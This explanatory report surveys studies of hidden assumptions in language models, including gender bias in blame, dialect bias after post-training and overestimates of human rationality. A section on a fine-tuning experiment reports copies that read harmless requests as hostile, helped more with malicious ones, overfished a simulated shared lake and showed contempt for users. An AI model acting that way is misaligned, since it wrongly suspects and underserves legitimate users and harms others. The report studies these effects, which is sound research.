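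To keep gender out of the plots, Si and colleagues had language models write them with placeholders for the wrongdoer and the victim. Other models then rejected plots with hidden gender cues, and human experts screened the rest. The researchers added genders only after this screening. Some scenarios concern couples and others public disputes, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work. In the public disputes, only the user's gender changes, and the other person's is not stated.

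Ten models answered both versions of every scenario, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers. The table gives the average difference between answers to men and answers to women.

| Measure (men minus women) | Couples | Public disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning words per answer | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Sympathetic or explanatory words per answer | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Share of the answer that shows empathy with the user | −9 points | −4 points |
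| Share of the answer that corrects or lectures | +14 points | +9 points |
| Score for putting all the blame on the user, from 0 to 100 | +23 | +6 |

In the scenarios about couples, all ten models leaned the same way on every measure. The gap between men's and women's blame scores ranged from 7.5 for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. GPT-5.4 averaged 90.2 for men and 67.9 for women. The gaps tended to be smaller for more serious misconduct, perhaps because it left less room for sympathy.

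The scores come from Gemini, which is one of the ten models. An answer that mentions "your girlfriend" reveals the user's gender, so Gemini might rate the same rebuke as harsher when it is addressed to a man. To check for this bias, Si and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 as a judge. It found a difference in the same direction as Gemini in 117 of 120 comparisons, though it could share Gemini's bias. They also had three people compare 200 pairs of answers without telling them the user's gender, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 76 to 83 percent of comparisons. Human readers can therefore see the difference too, even if its exact size depends on the judge.

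Other tests have found smaller gaps. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test in which models assigned men 0.16 points more fault than women on a scale from 0 to 7.

### Severity toward men or protectiveness toward women

Changing the beekeeper from a man to a woman also changes the wronged partner from a woman to a man. Either judging men who do wrong more harshly or being more protective of women who are wronged would therefore produce the gap in the scenarios about couples. The public disputes show that the user's own gender has some effect. But those disputes involve different stories from the scenarios about couples, so subtracting their gap of 6 from the couples' gap of 23 wouldn't isolate the effect of protectiveness.

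Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, changed each person's gender independently to separate the effects. They took 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole that describe a conflict with one other person, and had GPT-4o rewrite each into four versions: man against man, man against woman, woman against man and woman against woman. Four models then judged whether the poster was at fault.

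| Model | Odds of blame if the poster is a woman | Odds of blame if the other person is a woman | Net shift toward women, all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | × 0.65 | × 9.2 | 4.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | × 0.48 | × 8.1 | 2.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | × 0.74 | × 3.5 | 1.7 points |
| Qwen 32B | × 0.91 | × 2.7 | 5.2 points |

Both effects exist, but the other person's gender matters much more. For example, one poster refused to move near a partner's university because of rent and student debt. All four models excused the poster when both were men, but three of them blamed him when the partner was a woman.

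The odds ratios look much larger than the net shifts because they describe the change in odds for a single post. If a post has a 10 percent chance of getting a guilty verdict, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises that chance to about 51 percent. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it rises only to 0.9 percent. These models excused most posters almost regardless of gender, so the large ratio changes few verdicts.

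The share of verdicts that changed is also a poor measure of gender's influence, because randomness alone could produce as many changes. The share was 10.7 percent for GPT-5 mini. When Sharma and colleagues ran identical texts five times each, that model's verdicts matched the majority 90 to 93 percent of the time, which implies that two runs of the same text disagree in roughly 10 to 20 percent of cases. But randomness couldn't explain why 73 percent of the changes favored women.

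In stories about couples, changing one person's gender also turns a straight couple into a gay one or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 posts that weren't about romance. A woman as the other person still multiplied the odds of blame by 2 to 4. These ratios were smaller than in the original analysis, more likely because the models especially favor girlfriends and wives than because they judge same-sex couples differently. Judging same-sex couples differently would shift the man-man and woman-woman versions in the same direction, producing an interaction between the two genders. That interaction was close to zero in every model and never statistically significant.

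"Protective" may not be quite the right word either, because a matched pair shows that the two answers differ but not which one is wrong. Among the posts where Llama began to blame the original poster once the other person was a woman, Reddit's users had also blamed the poster in 44 percent, compared with 17 percent of the posts whose verdict didn't change. If Reddit was right in those 44 percent, the model's error was to excuse the same behavior toward a man, which could just as well be called indifference to men who are treated badly.

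The models also rated the other person's traits on scales from 1 to 10. When that person was a woman, they rated her as more reasonable, more harmed, more deserving of sympathy and less responsible for the conflict. The difference was about 0.3 to 0.6 points on most traits. Larger increases in sympathy usually went with a change of verdict, but that doesn't show that the sympathy caused the change.

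### The same answer with more reasoning

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026), Lee and Lai looked for differences between cases where the answer is the same. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Lee and Lai counted the tokens in those steps as a rough measure of how much work the model does.

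One paper adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much longer people take to sort words when the required pairing goes against a common association. A prompt told the model to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and then asked where "Steve" belongs. The instructions determine the correct answer, so a model that follows them shows no sign of bias in its final reply. In the paper's example, the model used 64 tokens of reasoning to put Steve under "career" and 192 to put him under "family".

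The preprint reports results for five models on ten sets of words, with 20 phrasings of each prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53 percent more tokens on average when the pairing went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of the ten sets. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects in eight sets. Two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B, mostly showed differences in the same direction.

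Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite on race and gender, using more tokens when the pairing was stereotypical. It often discussed bias in its reasoning and refused 21 percent of the prompts, usually the stereotypical ones. When o3-mini refused, it was mostly because the prompt asked for a pairing that went against a stereotype. Nearly all the models' refusals concerned race, so the final replies did differ on that subject. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main analysis.

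The token counts seem to measure how familiar a pairing is, whether or not it involves people. All five models also needed more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words than to pair flowers with them. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation, which is that models reason for longer when their initial guess conflicts with their later reasoning. A model that expects "career" to follow "Steve" might keep checking an instruction that contradicts this. The extra tokens would then show that the model has learned the stereotype, but not that it would give Steve and Sarah different career advice.

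Counting tokens is also an indirect way to study how a model processes a message. Researchers interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) doubt that a model's written reasoning reliably reflects how it reaches an answer. Probing the model's internal activity is a more direct way to look for an assumption about the user.

### Whether post-training removes an assumption or hides it

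Comparing a model before and after post-training gives the clearest evidence of whether post-training removed a stereotype or only changed how the model answers direct questions about it. If the stereotype were gone, indirect tests would find as little of it as direct questions do; otherwise, only the answers to direct questions would improve.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further using human feedback. They scored the favorability of the adjectives each model associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect was present, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between open and indirect answers grew because the open ones became more favorable. This comparison provides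 no good evidence that human feedback made the dialect bias worse.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training and reports that post-training made an indirect bias worse. When asked whether "black" goes with words for guilt, weapons and other negative things, the model agreed 49.6 percent of the time before post-training and 8.1 percent after. But when it had to assign "black" and "white" to such words itself, it assigned "black" to the negative ones 64.1 percent of the time before post-training and 91.4 percent after.

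Their explanation is that the finished model no longer represents "black" as a race in such lists, so whatever it learned about avoiding racism has no effect. In a smaller Llama model, replacing the internal activity for "black" and "white" with activity from a text about race reduced the bias from 97.3 to 71.2 percent.

That explanation makes the result less alarming. If the model treats "black" as a color, then matching it with "revolver" may reflect associations with guns and dark moods more than beliefs about people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the finished model assigned the bad words to the Black names only 38.5 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected by chance. So this experiment shows that the effects of post-training depend on what the model recognizes in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that a racial stereotype about people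 survived.

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security tools for AI, argue that post-training only moves stereotypes to less obvious places. The seven models they tested refused to link a group with a bad trait more often than with a good one. On questions about caste in India, the models refused 8.7 percent of the prompts with negative descriptions and 1.0 percent of those with positive ones. A model might therefore decline to call a lower caste "polluted" and still choose Brahmins, the highest caste, as "pure".

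Other results in the study fit its title poorly. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotypical option every time when asked directly which group should get authority or resources, but only 57 percent of the time when completing sentences, a less obvious test. If post-training had moved stereotypes from direct answers to indirect ones, the rate should be lower on the direct questions.

Post-training can also add a bias. Si and colleagues found that versions of a small Qwen model trained to follow instructions were often harsher toward men than the version with only pretraining. This may be because instruction training rewards a model for taking victims seriously and most of the victims in its examples are women, but nobody has tested this.

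Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't reliably reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used word-pairing tests on which earlier models had shown stereotypes, and reasoning reduced the bias only in some cases. In GAMA-Bench, reasoning didn't consistently narrow the gap between men and women and sometimes widened it.

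These studies suggest that post-training mostly changes answers in the kinds of situations it covers. Kondapally and colleagues found a small-scale example when they tried to remove the dialect bias from Llama 3.1 8B by training it to give each tweet in African American English the rating it had given the standard version. When the model rated one tweet at a time, as in training, the gaps shrank for about half of the traits but grew for some others. When it rated both versions together, the gaps grew for eight of the 12 traits.

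"Hidden" is then a misleading word for the dialect bias, because it suggests a single belief about Black people that the model expresses in one place and suppresses in another. More simply, the model may have learned separate patterns for the phrase "African Americans" and for the grammar of their dialect, and post-training may have corrected only one. Something like this follows from Resnik's calculation, since the odds between two answers don't change when raters reward both equally. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common datasets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike. Some of the feedback may even strengthen the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that reward models, which developers train to imitate raters, often give higher scores to text that isn't in African American English.

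A stereotype can disappear from one test without any change in another. The models that favored Black names in their average hiring ratings still penalized the dialect heavily.

### Where these assumptions come from

None of these audits shows that a model learned its assumptions from social media. Hofmann and colleagues used tweets and Sharma and colleagues used Reddit posts, but only as test material.

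Hofmann and colleagues suspect that the source is web text, including parodies in which people imitate Black speech to mock it. Some of these parodies are surely on social media. According to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics*, African American English makes up 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major training collections, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. With so few genuine examples, mockery could have more influence on what a model learns about the dialect, but so could schoolbooks that treat it as bad grammar or fiction that gives it mainly to criminals and comic characters.

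The source of the gender gap should be easier to test, because r/AmItheAsshole contains both the conflicts and the verdicts. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on the original threads and another on the same threads with the genders swapped in a random half. If the first copy became more protective of women than the second, and the difference recurred in repeated training runs, it would have come from how the forum's users treat men and women.

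## Assuming bad motives: an experiment with descriptions of users

Commenters on forums such as r/AmItheAsshole often guess at the motives of people whose side they haven't heard. A model trained on many such threads might learn to expect bad faith from people in general, including its users. Psychologists call the human version hostile attribution bias, the habit of seeing hostile intent in ambiguous behavior. If a tenant asked how to find out who owns their building, a chatbot with this bias might warn them about harassment instead of directing them to the property records.

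In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested whether text about people can produce such an expectation. They had a model write documents about people who use AI chatbots, rather than collecting real forum posts, and then further trained copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B on different versions of those documents.

### One thread, four motives

The documents came from 1,625 scenarios, each combining a role with a task, such as a brand strategist who uses a chatbot to analyze competitors. The researchers compiled the scenarios from OpenAI's and Anthropic's public reports on how people use chatbots. Gemma 4, an open Google model, then wrote each document in four versions. Each version gave AI users a different main motive: helping others (prosocial), exploiting others (antisocial), advancing their own legitimate goals, or just getting the task done.

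The documents imitated 30 genres, including press releases and journal articles. About a sixth of them imitated threads on Reddit, X or Hacker News, a forum for programmers. In one invented Reddit thread, a user reports new data on why people use chatbots and mentions the brand strategist. In the prosocial version, the strategist is looking for a gap in the market that could help a cooperative of artisans. In the antisocial version, the strategist is looking for psychological weaknesses in a competitor's clients, to manipulate them into breaking their contracts. One commenter in that version objects to the data, having only used a chatbot to organize a calendar and write to a landlord, and another replies that this person may be an outlier.

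This matching removes most of the differences that make Reddit and news hard to compare. Every copy got 12,358 documents about the same jobs and tasks, in the same genres, with the same invented names and nearly the same length. If only the antisocial copies become suspicious, the cause has to be the motives described in their documents, or something that comes with those descriptions, such as a gloomier tone. Kumar and colleagues trained three copies on each set so they could see how much the results varied by chance.

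The training changed how the copies described users. In 6.7 percent of cases, the original model chose an answer saying that people mainly use AI to exploit others. The antisocial copies did so in 97.8 percent of cases. Their trust in people in general also fell, from 4.00 to 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though the documents were about AI users. In another test, the researchers told the copies that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. The copies still gave different estimates of users' motives.

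### Hostile readings of harmless requests

To test whether the copies would suspect an individual user, Kumar and colleagues took 300 tasks from *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Each task has a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version. A dual-use request could serve either a good or a bad purpose. The researchers asked each copy whether the user's intent was positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the average probability of "negative".

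| Version of the request | Antisocial copies | Original model and all other copies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 78% | 2% or less |
| Dual-use | 99% | 23% or less |
| Malicious | 87–100% | 87–100% |

The antisocial copies' hostile readings are nearly useless for finding people who mean harm. If one request in 100 were malicious and we treated the probabilities as rates, these copies would call about 77 of the 99 harmless requests hostile. At most 1.3 percent of their hostile readings would then be correct, compared with at least 30 percent for the other models.

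Evidence of a user's kind purpose didn't make the antisocial copies less suspicious either. In another version of the test, each request followed five earlier ones from the same fictional user, which suggested either a kind or an exploitative purpose. For example, a college instructor asked for a lesson outline to help students with different levels of preparation, or for one that would give the instructor's own class an advantage over others. On dual-use requests, the other trained copies gave "negative" a probability 26 to 29 points higher after an exploitative history than after a kind one. For the antisocial copies, the difference was zero. A kind history didn't lower the probability from 99 percent, and an exploitative one could hardly have raised it.

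The copies' helpfulness changed much less. The researchers had them choose between full help, limited help, a clarifying question and refusal, scored from 1 for full help down to 0 for refusal. On harmless requests, the antisocial copies averaged 0.79, compared with 0.87 for the original model. A model can therefore suspect most of its users and still help them nearly as much as before, so someone who looked only at its helpfulness could easily miss the assumption.

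### A trust game

The researchers also used a trust game, which economists designed to study trust between strangers. The model starts with $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The game triples that amount, and the other player decides how much to return. If the model sends $4, the other player receives $12. If that player returns $5, the model ends up with $11 and the other player with $7. A model that sends x dollars and gets back a fraction r of the tripled amount ends up with

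10 − x + 3rx

Sending money is therefore profitable only if the other player returns more than a third of what they receive. A model that predicts a smaller share, and is maximizing only its own earnings, should send nothing.

In some rounds, the model first received a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had either been generous to earlier participants or exploited them by returning very little. In other rounds, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, and the other player kept the rest. Comparing the person with the device is a matched-pair test. The table gives the average amount sent.

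| Who decides the return, and their record | Original model | Prosocial copies | Antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, exploitative | $3.93 | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.64 | $5.4 | $7.19 |
| Person, generous | $6.21 | $8.6 | $7.26 |
| AI user, generous | $5.99 | $8.6 | $3.66 |
| Random device, generous | $5.13 | $8.9 | $8.98 |

Greed can't explain the difference between $0.08 and $7.19, because the device had returned as little as the person, and a player who wanted to make money would have sent nothing to either. The antisocial copies seem to have treated a person's bad record as a sign of bad intentions and a device's bad record as something else, perhaps bad luck. They also sent a generous AI user about half of what they sent a generous person.

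Other results fit less well. With no record, the antisocial copies expected a stranger to return $9.73 if they sent the full $10, while the original model expected $11.30. Yet the antisocial copies sent more, $3.47 compared with $1.54. The prosocial copies also sent more than the original, so further training on these documents may have made the copies send more whatever motive the documents described. With a generous AI user, the antisocial and prosocial copies both expected about $15 back, but the antisocial copies sent less than half as much. The prosocial copies sent an exploitative player nothing after three exchanges, but $4.3 after ten. The amounts sent are therefore an unreliable measure of what a copy expects of people, and the question about intent measures this more directly.

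### Suspicious of others, or exploitative itself?

The antisocial copies learned more than an assumption about users. They helped with malicious requests more than the original model did (0.27 compared with 0.03), although suspicion of users would be expected to make a model help less. They also chose the manipulative or callous option far more often on a personality test. In a simulated fishery, five agents shared a lake that would stay full if each caught 10 tons a month. When an antisocial copy replaced one of the original agents, it caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and none of the 15 groups sustained the fishery for a year. With a prosocial copy instead, 14 of 15 groups did. The documents contain many examples of people using AI to exploit others, so a copy could have learned both to expect exploitation and to practice it. The experiment can't fully separate these effects.

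The experiment rules out some other explanations. Many antisocial documents call the chatbot a weapon or a source of leverage, so the copies might have learned about chatbots rather than people. To test this, Kumar and colleagues had Gemma write a new antisocial set that mostly avoided describing the chatbot's role. Copies trained on it still agreed that users mainly exploit others. However, they sent the exploitative person $2.09 rather than $0.08, with large differences between training runs, so the $0.08 figure may depend on how the documents describe AI. Copies trained on text about misbehaving AI systems rarely endorsed the claim about users, and they sent little to either the exploitative person ($0.71) or the device ($1.19).

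Gloomy text might also make a model distrustful regardless of what the text says about people. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides some evidence for this, because trust depended on whether the beliefs a model had learned were positive or negative, whatever those beliefs were. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a copy of Qwen on stories about misfortunes that were nobody's fault, such as a late frost that ruins an orchard. That copy sent less money in the trust game but saw no more hostility in harmless requests than the original model did. Gloom could explain some of the low trust in the game, but not the 78 percent. The researchers trained only one copy on these stories, so this comparison is less certain than the main one.

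### The suspicious model flattered users less

Surprisingly, the antisocial copies were also the least sycophantic. Kumar and colleagues gave the models 300 requests for advice and had them state their assumptions about the user before replying. Another model then rated the replies on three five-point scales for social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of a user's actions, feelings or premises. The antisocial copies had the lowest average on each scale, between 2.5 and 3.6.

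One user, who had already done a lot for their husband that year, asked whether it would be wrong not to help him negotiate a discount on an engine part. The original model described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted balance. An antisocial copy described someone using the negotiation "as a tool for emotional leverage" to punish the husband. The antisocial copies used words about manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage in 36 percent of their descriptions of users, compared with at most 8 percent for the other models.

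The original model tended to affirm users more when it assumed they wanted validation (a correlation of 0.31). In the antisocial copies this correlation disappeared (−0.02), so they could assume that a user wanted validation and not give it. Less flattery is good for users if it comes from honesty, but in these copies it came with contempt for users. A developer who tested the models only for sycophancy would miss this and pick the antisocial one as the best.

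### What changed with a second model

Kumar and colleagues repeated much of the work with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The beliefs transferred just as strongly, and the antisocial copies again scored lowest on two of the three sycophancy scales. They also sent a stranger $1.1, compared with $3.4 for the prosocial copies.

But the antisocial copies didn't expect less in return. If they sent the full $10, they expected $13.2 back, while the prosocial copies expected $12.6. The antisocial copies again sent more to an exploitative device ($3.5) than to an exploitative person ($1.5), but the gap was much smaller than with Qwen. The prosocial copies sent the device $6.5, whereas with Qwen the antisocial copies had sent it more than the prosocial ones did. The fishery was less informative too, because all 15 groups made up entirely of prosocial copies also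 ran out of fish. The OLMo results don't include the test of attributed intent, so the 78 percent figure comes from copies of a single model.

### From invented documents to real posts

The experiment shows that training on text about people can change what a model expects of them. The copies trained on synthetic descriptions of AI users rather than on real posts, so the experiment doesn't show that training on posts from Reddit or X has this effect.

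The synthetic documents were also much more direct than forum posts. Each one stated or assumed that most AI users have a certain motive. Real posts usually accuse one person, such as a landlord or a sister-in-law, and the replies often disagree. A model might combine thousands of such accusations into a general expectation of bad faith, or it might learn only that people who post about their landlords are usually angry. The Toronto experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

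One result makes it more plausible that real text could have this effect. When antisocial documents made up only 1 percent of the training tokens and ordinary web text made up the rest, the copies' rate of endorsing the claim that users mainly exploit others was still 64.4 percent, compared with 13.3 percent after training on web text alone. That 1 percent consisted of about 130 different documents, and the copies trained on each about three times. But this was further training on a small collection, which gives a few documents more influence than they would have early in pretraining. In a pretraining collection of 10 trillion tokens, 1 percent would be 100 billion tokens, far more than 130 documents.

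In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) further trained four small models on two kinds of real posts from X, dated 2021 to 2023. "Junk" posts were shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The comparison posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no engagement. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. In a second experiment, another model sorted posts by quality instead.

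The popular short posts did more damage. With step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B answered 57.2 percent of a set of science questions correctly after training on these posts, compared with 72.1 percent after training on the long, ignored ones. It also became worse at finding information in long texts and more likely to follow harmful instructions. The researchers then gave the models a personality test about what they would do in various situations. The table shows two models' psychopathy scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

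| Model | Before training on posts | After long, ignored posts | After short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Llama's scores rose after training on posts from X, but Qwen's hardly changed, so the results don't show that X makes models callous in general. About half of Llama's increase came from posts that nobody had liked or shared, so popularity can't fully explain it.

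More importantly, this test measures how a model says it would behave, not what it assumes about other people. A model could choose ruthless options without expecting its users to be ruthless. Xing and colleagues didn't ask their models why someone might make a request. Both sets of training text came from X, so the study can't show how the effects of posts differ from those of news or books. The popular posts scored higher for anger and insults, but average scores were low in both sets, so the models weren't trained mainly on quarrels.

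Released models show little sign so far of having learned from online quarrels to expect the worst of people. The original Qwen model gave harmless requests at most a 2 percent chance of hostile intent. Kumar and colleagues also asked five leading models about people's motives for using AI, and all five put legitimate self-advancement first. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), GPT-4.1's expectations in a trust game closely matched those of people. Judging by its title, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) even reports the opposite tendency.

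An early version of OLMo, with pretraining and only a little conversational training, ranked task completion first among users' motives, rather than exploitation. This result covers one model and one kind of question, but it doesn't support the idea that post-training hides a more hostile expectation learned in pretraining.

### Counting hostile readings

The test of attributed intent is easy to run on any chatbot. A tester could collect 300 harmless requests, such as how to find out who owns a building or how to word a complaint to an employer, put each one in a new conversation, and ask whether the person's most likely motive is good, neutral or bad. The tester should vary the order of the options in case the model favors one position. The requests from Uppaal and colleagues are public, but they concern subjects where harm is possible, so a tester should add some about recipes and homework.

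The set also needs some clearly malicious requests, because otherwise a model that answers "neutral" to everything would look fair. If none of the 300 harmless requests gets a hostile reading, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent (3/300). This assumes the requests are a varied sample of the ones that matter.

Offering "bad" as an option may make the model more likely to choose it, so the tester should also ask an open question with some models or in some conversations: "Why is this person probably asking?" Someone then has to sort the answers, as psychologists do with the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire, which describes ambiguous events and asks people to explain them. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) used language models to score such answers. A tester could do the same, but people should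 check a sample, because a scoring model that tends to assume bad motives might find hostility that isn't there.

A hostile reading counts as an implicit assumption only if it also changes the model's answer. The tester should therefore send the same requests again without asking about motives, and compare how often the model refuses, warns or lectures. Varying who seems to be writing would show whether the model is more suspicious of some groups than others. For example, a tester could write the 300 requests in both African American English and Standard American English. When GPT-4.1 played a game, its trust in the other player depended on how that player was described, and stereotypes about warmth and competence predicted the differences well.

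To test whether forums cause models to assume bad motives, researchers could train two copies of a model on real threads about conflicts and run the same count on each. Both copies would get the same posts, but one would get the replies that accuse someone of bad intentions, and the other would get the replies that offer an innocent explanation. If the first copy described harmless requests as more hostile, the difference would come from how forum users explain each other's behavior, since both copies would have been trained on the same conflicts.

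## Assuming people are rational: predictions compared with real choices

The main experiment on this question is in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' predictions with a large record of real choices between gambles. The models predicted more rational choices than people had made. Training on forum threads might be expected to have the opposite effect, because the threads are full of bad decisions as well as bad motives.

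### Predicting which gamble people choose

The usual standard for a rational choice between gambles is expected value, which is the average payoff someone would get by taking the same gamble many times:

expected value = Σ probability × payoff

A gamble that pays $12 half the time and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × $12, or $6. Someone who chooses by expected value will prefer it to a sure $5, but many people would rather have the $5.

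Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people. They described the two gambles to a model and asked which one a person would choose. In one version the model had to answer immediately, and in the other it first reasoned step by step. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Model | Match with expected value: immediate answer | Match with expected value: after reasoning | Match with real choices: immediate answer | Match with real choices: after reasoning |
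|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value, about half the 0.94 for GPT-4o's predictions. These correlations imply that GPT-4o predicted the gamble with the higher expected value in about 97 percent of problems, while most participants chose it in only about 74 percent. When two lists of A-or-B answers each split about evenly, as this conversion requires, their correlation is 1 − 2d, where d is the share of items on which they differ. The errors that Liu and colleagues report fit this formula.

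(It may seem odd that predictions so close to expected value matched real choices at 0.61 when expected value itself matched them at 0.48. The 0.61 takes into account how many participants chose each gamble, whereas the 0.48 seems to count only which gamble the majority chose.)

Some of the participants' departures from expected value may have been sensible. A person who needs $5 for the bus home has a good reason to take the sure $5. The payment rule also gave people a reason to take risks. According to the prompts, participants received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus, and a loss meant no bonus. Suppose they could choose between a sure $1 and an even chance of winning $20 or losing $30. The gamble has an expected value of −$5, but its average bonus is $1, compared with 10 cents for the sure $1. The models were told this rule too, so they were wrong to ignore its effect when predicting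 choices, but they didn't necessarily misjudge how rational people are.

The prompt may also have encouraged the models to calculate, since it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A variation suggests that this wasn't the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices instead of a man's or woman's, the predictions it made after reasoning followed expected value less closely (0.87 instead of about 0.97) and matched real people's choices better (0.63 instead of about 0.54).

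Asking GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each gamble made its predictions slightly more accurate. Its typical error fell from about 40 percentage points to 36. The correlation between its predictions and expected value fell to 0.85, still far above the 0.48 for people's choices.

### Working out what someone likes

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone likes from what they chose. In one example, one person picks a bag with a single black candy over a bag with a red, a brown, a yellow and a blue one. Another person takes a bag of four candies, one of them black, because it is the only bag on offer. The model has to say which choice is stronger evidence that the person likes black candy.

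A standard formula for a mostly rational chooser gives each bag a probability that grows with its total value U to that person:

P(bag j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

If every candy is worth 1 to the first person, the bags are worth 1 and 4, and the chance of picking the black candy is e¹/(e¹ + e⁴), or about 5 percent. If black is worth 4 and the others 1 each, the chance is 50 percent. The choice is therefore strong evidence that the first person loves black candy, since it is more than ten times as likely if they do. The second person had only one bag to take, so their choice is no evidence of what they like.

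In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each one suggested a liking for a particular candy. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from a formula that assumes people choose rationally. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. This correlation was 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of candies.

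So people who often ignore expected value in their own choices still interpret other people's choices as if those people were rational, and the models do the same. Human reviewers may therefore share a model's mistakes about people, so their agreement doesn't show that the model is right. For example, a reviewer may approve the prediction that most people would take the even chance of $12, even if most people took the $5.

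The evidence that reviewers would make this mistake is indirect, though. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the gambling choices. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which people's predictions of others' choices were closer to expected value than their own choices were. That suggests people make the same error, but not that their error is as large as GPT-4o's.

### Does edited text hide people's mistakes?

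Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' error could come from their training text. Blog posts, news articles and books are edited to remove mistakes and bad logic, so a model might learn that people reason better than they actually do. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The paper's own results give some reason to doubt this explanation. GPT-4o's immediate predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with expected value, but the correlation rose to 0.94 when the same model reasoned first. The training text was the same in both cases. A simpler explanation is that a model asked to reason about two gambles works out which is worth more and predicts that people will choose it. In that case the error would have more to do with how developers train models to solve problems than with how writers describe people. It would also matter more for today's chatbots, many of which reason before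 they answer.

Researchers could test the editing explanation on forum text, because people post there without an editor. They could collect threads in which someone explains a decision about money, including oversights and regrets, and have another model rewrite each thread so that the person reasons correctly. The rewrite must change nothing else, including the tone. They would then further train one copy of a model on the original threads and another copy on the corrected ones.

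Each copy would then predict choices on gambles where people's real choices were recorded, answering both immediately and after reasoning. If the editing explanation is right, the copy trained on the original threads should less often predict that people choose the option with the higher expected value. But it might predict that choice too rarely. If it did so in 50 percent of problems when people make that choice in 74 percent, it would have replaced one wrong assumption with another. The researchers should also check that both copies can still calculate expected value when asked, because poor arithmetic could otherwise look like a more realistic view of people.

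### Newer models in a guessing game

Liu and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, on models that are now obsolete. Several later studies use a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest guess to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If the others all work that out and pick 33, the best guess is 22. Another step of reasoning lowers it to 15, and further steps bring it down towards 0. A player's guess therefore shows how many steps of reasoning the player expects from the others.

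Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had models play against opponents described as the people who took part in earlier experiments (*Strategizing with AI*, 2025). Students in one of those experiments guessed 36.7 on average, while the models' average guesses ranged from 2.8 to 22.2. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the models as playing "too smart" and losing.

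But a model can guess below people's average without overestimating them, because the winning number is also below the average. If students average 36.7, the best guess is two-thirds of that, or 24.5. The table compares the models' average guesses with the best guess for four experiments, calculated from people's real averages. A guess below the best guess means the model overestimated how far people would reason.

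| Opponents and target | Best guess | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini Flash | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, half the average | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
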